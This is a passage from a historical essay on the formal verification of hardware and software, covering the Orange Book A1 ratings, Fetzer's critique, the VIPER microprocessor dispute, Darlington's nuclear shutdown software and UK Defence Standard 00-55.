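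The main argument has to show that if the gap between good clocks is less than δ during one period between adjustments, it is also less than δ during the next. Lamport and Melliar-Smith had dropped some very small quantities to simplify the arithmetic, so they showed only that the next gap was approximately less than δ. It could be slightly more, and then the argument could not be repeated for the period after that. Rushby and von Henke put the small quantities back and found that the exact proof was no more complicated.

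The first lemma was supposed to show that the measured difference between two good clocks is small, but its proof was circular. One step relied on a clock's behaviour at a time that depended on the measured difference, and the clock was certain to be good at that time only if the difference was already small. Rushby and von Henke fixed this by assuming a limit on the measured difference. Anyone who builds the hardware now has to make sure that the hardware respects this limit.

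The algorithm survived, but the conditions for using it changed slightly. Rushby and von Henke stressed that the substance of the argument was still Lamport and Melliar-Smith's. They also noted that, as far as they knew, the "social process" described by De Millo and colleagues had not caught the flaws. Lamport and Melliar-Smith's paper was important and its proof unusually careful, so it ought to have attracted good readers.

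Yet Rushby and von Henke still thought readers were necessary. They believed the algorithm was correct because working through the proof with the prover had forced them to understand it, "not because our theorem prover says it is". They considered the readable proof they extracted to be their main contribution. One reader, Bill Young, then repeated the work with a different prover and noticed that perfect clocks could not satisfy their definition of a good clock. The definition required a clock's error to be strictly less than a bound, but for perfect clocks both are zero. Rushby and von Henke corrected the definition, then used their tool to show that their axioms were consistent.

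### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, many people could use a Department of Defense computer at the same time from remote terminals, including some who had no clearance for the secrets stored on it. MITRE (1979), a non-profit contractor, proposed criteria by which a government laboratory could evaluate commercial systems. In 1981 the department made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for evaluation, and in August 1983 the department's new Computer Security Center published the final criteria, known as the Orange Book after the color of the cover. The edition usually cited, Department of Defense (1985), made the criteria mandatory for the department's own evaluations.

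The Orange Book has seven classes, and each adds to the one before:

| Class | What a system in this class offers |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing beyond having gone through an evaluation |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other |
| C2 | The system identifies each user and records what they do |
| B1 | Data carry secrecy labels, and users cannot override the rules about them |
| B2 | A formal model of the rules, a more structured design and a search for hidden ways to leak data |
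| B3 | A small, simple enforcement mechanism that resists tampering |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a formal specification and verification of the design |

A program may read a file only if its user's clearance is at least as high as the file's label, and may write to a file only if the label is at least as high as the clearance. The second rule stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into an unclassified file. The parts of a computer that enforce these rules make up its Trusted Computing Base. The A1 proofs are about the Trusted Computing Base, so it is not the same as the trusted base of a proof.

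To reach A1, a manufacturer had to write a formal model of the rules and prove that the model was consistent with its axioms. The manufacturer also had to write a formal top-level specification, describing everything the Trusted Computing Base does as seen from outside, and show that it agreed with the model using "a combination of formal and informal techniques". The last step, linking the specification to the code, required only an informal argument. Somebody could go through the two by hand and record which code implemented which part of the specification.

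If a programmer reversed the comparison of clearance and label in one rarely used routine, the specification and every proof about it would still be correct. Only the person matching the code to the specification, or the testers who tried to break into every A1 candidate, could catch the mistake. SIFT had the same weakness, and a member of the Computer Security Center had sat on NASA's panel a month before the Orange Book came out. But a manufacturer seeking an A1 rating at least had to account for the code it shipped, and independent evaluators examined that account.

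The department acknowledged the limit. In a section called "Beyond Class A1", it looked forward to proofs of the source code "where feasible" and to checks on compilers and hardware, and it wrote that proving the code of an operating system had turned out to be difficult. The tools were also a concern, and the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989) set out what the center expected of companies that built them.

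### What a buyer could learn from "A1"

The first A1 system was Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). It grew out of Air Force work on a secure front end for Multics, a large time-sharing system. Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a kernel verification*, called it the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification.

SCOMP's method of proof came from an earlier project. According to the newsletter EDP Analyzer (1979), the Defense Department hired SRI in 1973 to design a highly secure operating system and to be able to prove that it was secure. SRI called the system PSOS, for Provably Secure Operating System, but "provably" described an aim. SRI specified the design, but nobody built the whole system. The project's lasting product was the Hierarchical Development Methodology, SRI's way of specifying a system in layers. SRI tried the method on SIFT but abandoned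 it there, partly because it could not handle processors running in parallel. Honeywell used it successfully on the SCOMP kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. SCOMP was also known as KSOS-6, one of two systems in a programme to build secure operating systems around small kernels. The other, KSOS-11, was for a Digital minicomputer.

A buyer has to trust not only the kernel but also some programs outside it, such as those for administrators, because they need permission to break the ordinary rules. *Trusted software verification* (1985), a case study of SCOMP, acknowledged that researchers knew much less about verifying these programs than about verifying kernels.

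The evaluators, Padilla and Benzel (1985), wrote in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* that the special feature of the A1 rating was the assurance that came from formal specification and verification. They added that Honeywell had corrected every implementation flaw found in testing, but that they could not guarantee there were no others. Readers tended to remember the assurance rather than the caveat. In January 1985, Jeff Glass described the rating in a post to an online discussion. Glass (1985), in *Unix (In)Security*, wrote that SCOMP's kernel and trusted software had been "formally specified and verified". This is close to the official wording, but a programmer could easily take it to mean that somebody had proved the code.

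The Department of Defense still required the authority responsible for each installation to approve a rated product for classified work there. The evaluation report was meant to help with that decision by describing the product's strengths and weaknesses. Government buyers could learn much more from it than from the rating alone, but other buyers might not see it. The final report on Multics, which received a B2 rating, was restricted to government agencies and their contractors, according to Multicians, a website run by the system's former developers. When they tried years later to get permission to publish it, nobody at the National Security Agency could find a copy.

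A buyer who had only the A1 rating still had more evidence than most suppliers offered. The rating was good evidence that the manufacturer had thought hard about the security rules, and that a skilled team had tried and failed to find a flaw in the design. It was weaker evidence about the code, and no evidence about whether the system suited the buyer's purpose.

Few manufacturers thought such systems worth building. The department had warned in the Orange Book that companies would have little reason to build them while customers saw them as useful only for national security. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers, designed to run several ordinary operating systems on one machine and to reach A1. One of its managers, Steven Lipner, had helped to review the Orange Book. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, before it received a rating.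 An international scheme called the Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book.

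## The VIPER microprocessor, and whether a physical machine can be proved correct, 1985 to 1991

The proofs for SIFT and the A1 operating systems were about designs, and they all assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Hoare had hoped that researchers would one day prove the hardware correct too. In September 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in Communications of the ACM that no proof could guarantee what a physical machine will do. By then, British companies were advertising a microprocessor called VIPER, which they said came with a proof that the chip was correct.

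### Fetzer's argument and the replies

*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) depends on a distinction between algorithms and programs. An algorithm, such as binary search, is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it as they can about triangles. A program, in Fetzer's sense, causes a physical machine to behave in some way. Whether the machine does so depends on its circuits and power supply, which people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer thought that advocates of verification proved something about the algorithm and then claimed it for the running machine. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

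For example, a proof of the repaired binary search can account for 32-bit arithmetic, but it still assumes that the processor adds correctly. Someone could prove that from the adder's design, but only by assuming that the transistors switch as they should. Eventually the assumptions are about how silicon behaves, and only observation supports them.

Ten computer scientists answered Fetzer in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They included Gerhart, who had catalogued errors in published proofs, and von Henke, who was then finding such errors by machine. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. Their main objection was that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee. Fetzer had cited hardly any of the research literature, in which, they said, researchers carefully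 stated the limits of proofs. He had also written, wrongly, that assembly language programs do not lend themselves to verification.

Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He conceded that the sentence about assembly language might be literally false. He argued that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, but denied having concluded that it was useless. Peter Denning, the journal's editor in chief, defended the decision to publish, saying that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

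Fetzer cited Hoare and Dijkstra as evidence that somebody did hold the view he was attacking. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise left out the words about the environment when he quoted this sentence in a survey of the dispute, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to complain. Dudley also noted that in 1986 Hoare had called computers "mathematical machines" but then admitted that "all the actual evidence" was against such principles. Fetzer had quoted only the first part. Fetzer was attacking something Hoare had written, but Hoare's full statements were more guarded.

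The more careful replies conceded more. Barwise (1989) reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that three letter writers, Bevier, Smith and Young, described verification as a physical science whose goal is highly accurate prediction. They argued that the difference between a physical AND gate and the corresponding logical function is too small to matter, and that anyone who refuses to rely on such models must give up physics as well. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal invited to put the dispute in perspective, thought that advocates had oversold verification and that Fetzer had misunderstood the purpose of a proof. In their view, a proof gives people a reason to believe that a program will run correctly, but does not explain why it does.

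Barwise noticed that these defenders still claimed to be dealing with real computers but had given up the claim to mathematical certainty. He thought they had given it up too quickly. A theorem gives certainty about a mathematical model, and it is useful to the extent that the model fits the machine. Engineers usually have good grounds for trusting their models of computers, because they built the computers. Barwise was more worried about models of the surroundings and the users, especially in systems such as air traffic control, where unexpected situations are always a danger.

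In a mailing-list post headed *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify any real program. If a specification is so weak that everything satisfies it, a single step of logic proves that a real program on real hardware meets it. But such a specification is of no use to a customer, and proving that a program meets a useful one requires premises about the machine.

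Fetzer was therefore right that a useful proof about a machine is always conditional. The same is true of calculations about bridges and satellites, and engineers rely on those because they have good evidence for the conditions. Dudley's comparison seems the best one, that people can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be. Engineers can still prove that a design meets its specification and then gather evidence that the chip matches the design. Fetzer's argument also doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular proof is complete, which was the main trouble with VIPER.

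### A chip designed for proof

Both sides of the dispute cited Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge on VIPER. The ten signatories recommended one of her technical reports as a current example of verification. Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper about the limits of such work, while acknowledging that she rejected his analysis.

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. Cullyer wrote in *Hardware integrity* that they did not want to use commercial chips in safety-critical equipment because manufacturers described their instruction sets imprecisely and changed the internal design of a popular chip over the years they sold it. Pygott (1990) listed VIPER's intended uses in *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*: weapon arming and fuzing, fly-by-wire aircraft,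 and nuclear reactor instruments.

The designers kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it. It had a handful of registers and needed only 4,000 to 5,000 logic cells. It did not allow interrupts, the signals that make an ordinary processor drop one task for another. It stopped if it reached an illegal instruction or if the memory failed to respond in time. A later version, VIPER1A, could run in pairs, with both chips halting if their results differed.

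A single proof from the instruction set down to the gates was beyond the methods of the 1980s, so the team described VIPER at four levels. An addition looks different at each of them:

- The *top-level specification* gives only the result. The register now holds the sum, and the program counter has moved on by one.
- The *major-state model* breaks the instruction into events, such as fetching it, reading the memory and doing the arithmetic.
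- The *block model* describes the main components, including the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and how data pass between them at each tick of the clock.
- The *gate-level design* lists the logic gates and their connections, in enough detail for a manufacturer to make the chip.

By the end of 1989, the links between these descriptions stood as follows:

| Link | Work done | Status |
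|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | A hand proof by Cullyer, then a proof by Cohn using a proof assistant | Proved by machine |
| Major states to blocks | Cohn considered it and gave it up for technical reasons | Left open |
| Top level directly to blocks | Cohn derived the effect of each instruction by machine, and the designers inspected the results | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with selected inputs, and later an automatic analysis of most of VIPER1A | Checked, but not formally proved |
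| Gates to physical chip | Tests, and a plan for a second, independent gate-level design | Outside any proof |

### What Cohn proved

RSRE hired the Cambridge group in 1986 to do the upper-level proofs with HOL. Cohn finished the first in January 1987. Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, stated the theorem roughly as follows. Let state(n) be the contents of the memory and visible registers at step n of the major-state model, and let NEXT be the top-level rule for carrying out one instruction. If an instruction begins at step n and takes d steps, then

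state(n + d) = NEXT(state(n)).

A call to a subroutine at a fixed address, for example, takes four steps, so the theorem for that case is state(n + 4) = NEXT(state(n)). The major-state model had 24 possible paths. Cohn proved the equation for each path and then proved that the conditions for choosing between paths covered all possibilities.

Cullyer's hand proof had taken three weeks, while the machine version took six person-months and more than a million steps of inference. The machine version exposed mistakes that Cullyer had missed. For example, when the major-state model fetched an instruction, it checked whether the *previous* instruction was legal. The chips did not have this fault. The manufacturers were already building them when Cohn started, and seem to have worked from different documents.

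The theorem was also weaker than it sounds, because both descriptions used the same unexamined expression for the ALU. If the formula for addition had been wrong, the error would have appeared on both sides of the equation and the proof would still have succeeded. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, wrote that verification at this level "does not actually ensure very much".

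The arithmetic had to be right in the block model, which RSRE had supplied partly as formulas and partly as a drawing. Because nobody can reason formally about a drawing, Cohn had to translate it into logic, guessing at some connections from matching names. Her first version had two lines swapped, yet it led to results that looked plausible. She found the mistake later, during an unsystematic reading.

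She then derived what the block model does for each kind of instruction, but stopped in May 1988, after more than seven million steps of inference, without proving that the results matched the top-level specification. Some of the missing steps were easy for a person. For example, to add two 32-bit words, the top-level specification extends each to 33 bits by repeating its leftmost bit, adds them, and keeps the last 32 bits of the result. The block model adds the words directly and keeps the last 32 bits. Repeating a leftmost 1 increases a number by 2³², and repeating a 0 changes nothing, so the two sums can differ only by a multiple of 2³², which does not affect the last 32 bits.

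HOL did not yet have a library of theorems about strings of bits, so even this argument would have needed much groundwork. Other cases were harder. Cohn described some of the additions, subtractions and comparisons as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". She gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

### Checking the gates by simulation

Pygott had compared the gates with the block model by a method the team called intelligent exhaustion. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, usually too many to try one by one. But an input does not always affect the output. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a simulator can mark the other input "unknown" and cover both cases at once. Covering every pattern this way is as good as trying each one separately.

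Pygott needed more than 6,000 patterns for VIPER, and they exposed errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but nobody proved that they covered every case. Arithmetic was also a problem because nearly every input affects the result. Checking the final carry of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. The team therefore checked the ALU in eight four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the ALU as a whole.

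The simulations used a version of the block model written in ELLA, a hardware design language, while Cohn's proofs used one written in logic. People had translated one version into the other by hand, and no theory related the two languages, so nobody could prove the translation correct.

### Two reviews of the claim

Cohn worried about how people were describing VIPER. Her 1989 paper argued, much as Fetzer had, that nothing can be proved about a designer's intention or a physical chip. A proof connects two descriptions, and either may be wrong. But most of the paper dealt with problems that a seller could fix. Cohn wanted any claim that a device was "verified" to state how detailed the descriptions were, which behaviours they left out and what the proof assumed.

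VIPER's top-level specification omitted some safety features. It did not cover resetting the chip or stopping it when the memory failed to respond, so even a complete chain of proofs could not show whether VIPER did either correctly. Cohn had to assume that neither event happened while an instruction was running. She disclaimed any expertise in reliability, but guessed that such abstract correctness contributed fairly little to the reliability of a real system compared with other factors, such as staff training and mechanical parts.

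NASA had meanwhile commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a verification company in Texas. After interviewing the designers and the Cambridge group in April 1989, Brock and Hunt examined each link in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). They concluded that VIPER had been "extensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. The one finished machine proof did not connect to any of the others, because Cohn's later work had bypassed the major-state model.

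Brock and Hunt also found a gap in VIPER's top-level specification, which defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and never related those strings to signed integers. To prove that a VIPER program adds two signed integers correctly, a programmer needs a theorem that if the chip adds a and b to give c and does not signal an overflow, then c = a + b. Nobody could prove that theorem from the specification. Brock and Hunt therefore asked for a specification of integers, as well as a completed version of Cohn's proof, a proof for the whole ALU and a more rigorous method for the gates. Pygott included an annex on VIPER's arithmetic in RSRE's revised specification of 1990.

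Computational Logic was not a neutral reviewer, because it was developing its own verified microprocessor, the FM8502, and Brock and Hunt compared VIPER with it throughout. Still, the comparison showed that their standard was achievable, since a single theorem prover had checked the FM8502 proofs from the gates up to a compiler. Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had also independently reached the same conclusion about VIPER.

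Kershaw, the VIPER project leader, accepted most of the review in his foreword to it. He agreed that the upper-level proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic. He defended intelligent exhaustion as sound but admitted that it depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort". For that reason, the team had rechecked the gates of VIPER1A in August 1989 with a new automatic tool, NODEN, which confirmed everything except the circuits that compare paired chips. The designers were confident in VIPER because of informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips.

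Kershaw added that, as "Fetzer and others" had pointed out, nobody could strictly claim a proof of any physical device. This was true, but Brock and Hunt's complaint was about missing links between one written description and another, where even Fetzer accepted that proof was possible.

### The wording in the advertisements

The claim that Brock and Hunt examined had appeared in both the designers' publications and marketing material. Cullyer and Pygott reported in the abstract of *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (1987) that the team had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the specification. Cohn quoted a brochure from Charter Technologies, a small English firm that was the main seller of VIPER tools, and an article by Cambridge Consultants, which was designing equipment around the chip.

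| Date | Source | Wording | Work on the proof at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | Cullyer and Pygott | "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to a top-level specification" | Top link proved by machine; gates simulated |
| December 1987 | Charter Technologies | "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it" | The same, with the block-level proof unfinished |
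| Summer 1988 | Cambridge Consultants | "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification" | Cohn had stopped work on the block-level proof |
| June 1990 | Pygott | "in an attempt to show" that VIPER designs are correct | Cohn's criticism published; Brock and Hunt's in draft |

Charter's wording was the strongest because it was about the chip itself. Cohn was willing to excuse that as imprecise language, but she was harder on the sentence about the gates. She said it "could be called a false claim", since nobody had formally proved anything at or near that level. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such statements to mean that a design could not fail.

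The designers had been more careful in the body of their paper than in its abstract. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account in Nature, *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991), they made clear in the body that part of the chain was still under construction. But the technical press left out this qualification and reported that mathematicians had proved VIPER free of design faults.

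### Charter Technologies against the Ministry of Defence

MacKenzie describes Charter's attempt to sell VIPER in *Knowing Machines*, a later collection that reprints the article. In 1988, Charter signed a contract with the Ministry of Defence to sell and support RSRE's software tools for VIPER. It also bought a licence for the system that customers would use to build prototypes. It marketed VIPER actively, but sales were poor. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project had adopted the chip, and its only civil use was in a signalling system for railway crossings in Australia.

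In September 1989, Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, met Cullyer at a seminar, and news of the American review came out. The draft faxed from Texas had Cullyer's signature on it and "agreed" written repeatedly in the margin. By then Cullyer had left RSRE. Charter informally asked the ministry to compensate it for its losses, then went to members of parliament and the press. In January 1991, it sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by saying there was a proof. The ministry vigorously contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on the case.

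Nobody had found a fault in the chips. The dispute was about whether the work on them amounted to a proof, and MacKenzie thought the judges would have had to decide what a mathematical proof is, at least for computer systems. Robert Boyer and J Moore had given one possible definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed mechanical rule to earlier ones. By that definition, only the top link had a proof.

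Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended VIPER after the litigation stopped. He objected that such a definition would leave most of mathematics unproven, and said that the social processes De Millo and colleagues described were "good enough for mathematicians, and good enough for me". Barwise had made a related point during the dispute over Fetzer, that people wrote correct proofs for thousands of years before logicians invented formal ones.

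Thomas was right about mathematics, but his definition would have supported only part of the claim. It would allow the short argument about 32-bit addition given above, though it would not give a reason to believe that 6,000 patterns covered every case, or settle the results that Cohn had found neither obviously correct nor incorrect. A mathematician would not expect a journal to accept a proof with those steps missing.

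A court might also have decided the case without defining proof. In a misrepresentation case, a judge normally asks whether the statement was false, whether the claimant relied on it, and whether the claimant lost money as a result. Charter had printed the claim in its own brochure before it signed the 1988 contract. MacKenzie also gives reasons for VIPER's poor sales that had nothing to do with proof. Customers preferred chips whose bugs they already knew, VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses, and government policy prevented the ministry from making its contractors use it. Charter could therefore have lost on either reliance or loss. But a ruling in its favour would have been a warning to other sellers that "proved" is a statement of fact for which they could be liable.

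In April 1991, the ministry itself drew part of the distinction in Defence Standard 00-55, where it preferred formal proof to what it called "rigorous argument".

### MacKenzie's explanation, and the certainty trough

In 1987, MacKenzie and two colleagues, Pelaez and Fleck, predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. They reasoned that mathematicians have accepted different kinds of argument at different times, and that disagreements which are harmless in a university would become expensive once companies and regulators depended on proofs. The VIPER dispute came close to confirming their prediction. MacKenzie later predicted lawsuits about the rules of logic inside formal proofs, such as whether one may prove that something exists by showing that its non-existence leads to a contradiction. The VIPER dispute did not depend on any question of that kind.

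MacKenzie's best-known idea about who trusts technology, the *certainty trough*, came from his research on nuclear missile guidance. It is a curve showing how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from making it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, who know the weaknesses of their evidence. It is low among people at a middle distance, who use or promote the technology but did not produce the evidence for it. It rises again among outsiders and those committed to a rival technology. MacKenzie sketched the curve from interviews and historical research about missile accuracy, without measuring people's confidence in a survey.

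He did not use the term in his essay on VIPER, but it fits part of the story. Cohn, who had done the proofs, described them most cautiously, while Charter and the technical press, who had done none, made the boldest claims. Brock and Hunt, who worked on a competing processor, were sceptical.

Other parts fit less well. The designers made the claim about the gates in the abstract of their own paper before Charter published its brochure. An advertisement shows what a company wants its customers to believe, which may differ from what its staff believe. Most of the potential users, who should have been the most certain of all, did not buy the chip.

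## What nuclear, defence and aviation regulators accepted as proof, from 1987

No court ever ruled on VIPER, but regulators could not leave such questions open, because operators were waiting to start reactors and fly aircraft. From the late 1980s, authorities in nuclear power, defence and civil aviation each had to decide what evidence about software was good enough, and none accepted a proof alone as sufficient. The Atomic Energy Control Board of Canada (AECB) demanded something close to a proof for the shutdown computers of a nuclear power station, then licensed the station and told the owner to redesign the software.

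### The shutdown computers at Darlington

Each of the four reactors at the Darlington station, east of Toronto, has two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software. The programs were small. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, counted 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembly language in the rod system.

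In 1982 the AECB told the utility, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to computers, provided the system stayed simple. Its staff later found that programmers had started coding before anyone issued the specification. By the end of 1986 the staff were sure there was a serious problem but did not know what it was. In 1987 the board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University, who reported that the documents were too imprecise for anyone to tell whether the code was correct. Parnas wanted the software restructured so that each likely change would affect only one part of it. Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), refused because the code had a good test record and imitated a hardware system at another station, and because they thought a rewrite might introduce new errors.

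The AECB was reluctant to rely on the test record. Kurt Asmis, who had headed the responsible division, later explained that engineers test a containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure and can then trust it at every lower pressure, but a program that works on two almost identical inputs can still fail on one between them. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, he called software testing "purely anecdotal" and wrote that the board therefore decided to put inspection on a mathematical footing.

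Parnas proposed the method in January 1989. A group at AECL rewrote the requirements as tables of mathematical conditions. A second team, at Ontario Hydro, worked out from the code what each routine did and recorded that in tables too. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables, and representatives of the AECB went through the results with the companies.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a routine decides whether to trip, or shut down, the reactor:

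```
margin = limit - pressure
if margin <= 0:       trip = yes
if margin >= band:    trip = no
```

If neither condition holds, trip keeps its earlier value. The second team's table would leave out the working variable, margin, and give the result in terms of the pressure alone. Comparing it with the requirements might give this:

| Pressure | Trip according to the requirements | Trip according to the code |
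|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | yes | yes |
| Exactly at the limit | as before | yes |
| Below the limit by less than band | as before | as before |
| Below the limit by band or more | no | no |

The second row is a discrepancy, but it is harmless because the code shuts the reactor down slightly early. Ontario Hydro's safety division had to judge each real discrepancy, and the programmers changed the code only if safety was at risk.

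The teams did all this by hand, laying out tables in Microsoft Excel. The work took about 35 person-years. Alan Wassyng, a contractor, signed on for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system. The shutdown computers cost 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of which went to verification. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save it 1 million. Delaying the station cost 20 million dollars a month in interest. Estimates of the delay ran from two months to a year, which puts the interest between 40 and 240 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also holding up the station.

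The two sides never agreed on what the review had achieved. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that the system had already been good enough and that they had needed formal methods only to get the licence. Parnas said that the review had exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. The two sides also gave different accounts of what Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert hired by Ontario Hydro, had found. The utility's staff recalled that she found the code reviewable, while the AECB recorded that her findings were much like its own. Craigen and colleagues, whose survey the AECB helped to fund, concluded that the inspection had led to a few changes for safety.

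None of this was formal proof. Williams (1992) said so explicitly in *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a report for an American government laboratory, noting that people had simply compared tables. But Richard Taylor, who checked the work for the AECB, wrote many proofs independently and questioned Ontario Hydro whenever the results differed. He was the kind of attentive reader that De Millo and colleagues had said no program proof would ever find, though a regulator had to pay for his work.

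The AECB licensed Darlington for full power in February 1990. In its letter, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because any change might have forced the board to repeat the whole inspection.

Ontario Hydro and AECL spent much of the next decade on the redesign. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, say that engineers now wrote both the requirements and the design as tables, so that they could check the software in two smaller steps, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. The regulator no longer reviewed everything, but chose part of the finished software and examined it in detail. The developers could not predict which part it would choose, so they had to do all of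 the work properly. Wassyng helped to build the new method and is not a neutral judge of it, but the audit is a sensible way to use a small staff. Lawford and Wassyng complain that people still cite the cost of the first inspection as a reason to dismiss tables.

### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to make proof a requirement in its contracts. Hansard's *HC Deb 11 April 1989 vol 150 cc517-8W* (1989) records a parliamentary question about whether the ministry's new standard, 00-55, would make formal methods compulsory. The minister, Tim Sainsbury, replied that consultation would decide how far it would do so. Hansard also records him saying later that month that the ministry preferred international standards but had found no adequate one for safety-related software.

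The draft that followed in May listed eight approved methods, among them HOL, which Cohn had used on VIPER, and Z, a notation for specifications based on set theory. The ministry dropped the list before it published the interim standard in April 1991. The standard required suppliers of safety-critical software to write the specification in both English and formal mathematics, and to check one against the other, for instance with a prototype. They then had to verify the design against the specification and the code against the design, by formal proof or rigorous argument, and could use only approved compilers. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, considered the standard especially important for users of Z because it bound a large and influential part of British industry.

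Tierney (1991) called the release of the draft controversial in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. Peter Amey, who was at the launch of the interim standard, recalled in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (2004) that industry's representatives queued up to say that it "wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't even be tried". He thought they resisted because managers ask their best programmers about new methods, and those programmers owe their standing to the old ones. The resistance had other grounds too, since Williams reports that studies paid for by the ministry itself had found proofs expensive and perhaps not ready for large systems. They also identified a risk in inferring a system's properties from proofs about its parts.

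At least one project did what the interim standard asked. SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can land or take off safely in a given wind and sea, came from Praxis, the company that later employed Amey. King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, report about 150 proofs about the specification and some 9,000 small theorems about the code. *Fault Breakdown*, a table of the project's results, gives each activity's share of the faults found and of the total effort. The last column here divides the first figure by the second:

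| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.25% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Proof about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

These figures come from one project and treat all faults as equally serious. They also depend on the order of the work, since later activities cannot find faults that earlier ones removed. Even so, proofs that did not involve code found by far the most faults for the effort spent. System tests also caught problems outside the formal model, which no proof could have found. For instance, the crew had to be able to replace circuit boards while SHOLIS was running, and nobody could express that requirement in Z.

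In August 1997 the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim text with *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). The old title had said "safety critical", and the new standard covered less dangerous software too. It demanded formal methods most firmly at the highest levels of risk. Suppliers also had to write a software safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the software was safe enough for its use. The demands for formal methods created a market for proof software. Escher Technologies' *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods* carries a testimonial from an engineer at General Dynamics UK who had bought the company's proof software to satisfy 00-55 at the top level.

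The ministry then let suppliers choose their own methods, as long as they could argue that the result was safe. McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, describes reviews that drew on industry's experience and led the ministry to rework its main system safety standard, 00-56. The new version came out in December 2004, and the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete the following April. The change made some sense, because a rule that demands proof controls how a supplier works without showing how safe the equipment is. Such a rule also makes it hard to offer software already built to a civil standard.

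It also left buyers with few requirements to hold suppliers to. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, explains that the ministry had expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software, but several attempts to write it had failed. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded standards. The ministry reissued it in December 2014 and revised it in April 2016, under a title about the safety of "programmable elements". It now sets requirements for achieving and assuring the integrity of a design, a much looser demand than formal proof.

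### How long a test would have to run

All these authorities' jobs would have been easier if they could have run the software for long enough and counted the failures. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion per flight hour, the same target NASA set for SIFT.

Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, and that the test conditions match those in service. In a very short time h, the chance of no failure is 1 − rh. A test of T hours contains T/h such intervals, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rh) multiplied by itself T/h times, which approaches e^(−rT) as h shrinks. The testers want a run so long that a system with failure rate r would probably not have survived it. If a is the largest chance of being fooled that they will accept, then e^(−rT) = a, and therefore

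T = −ln(a) / r.

For a = 0.01, −ln(a) is about 4.6. With r at one in a billion, T comes to 4.6 billion hours:

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free test needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
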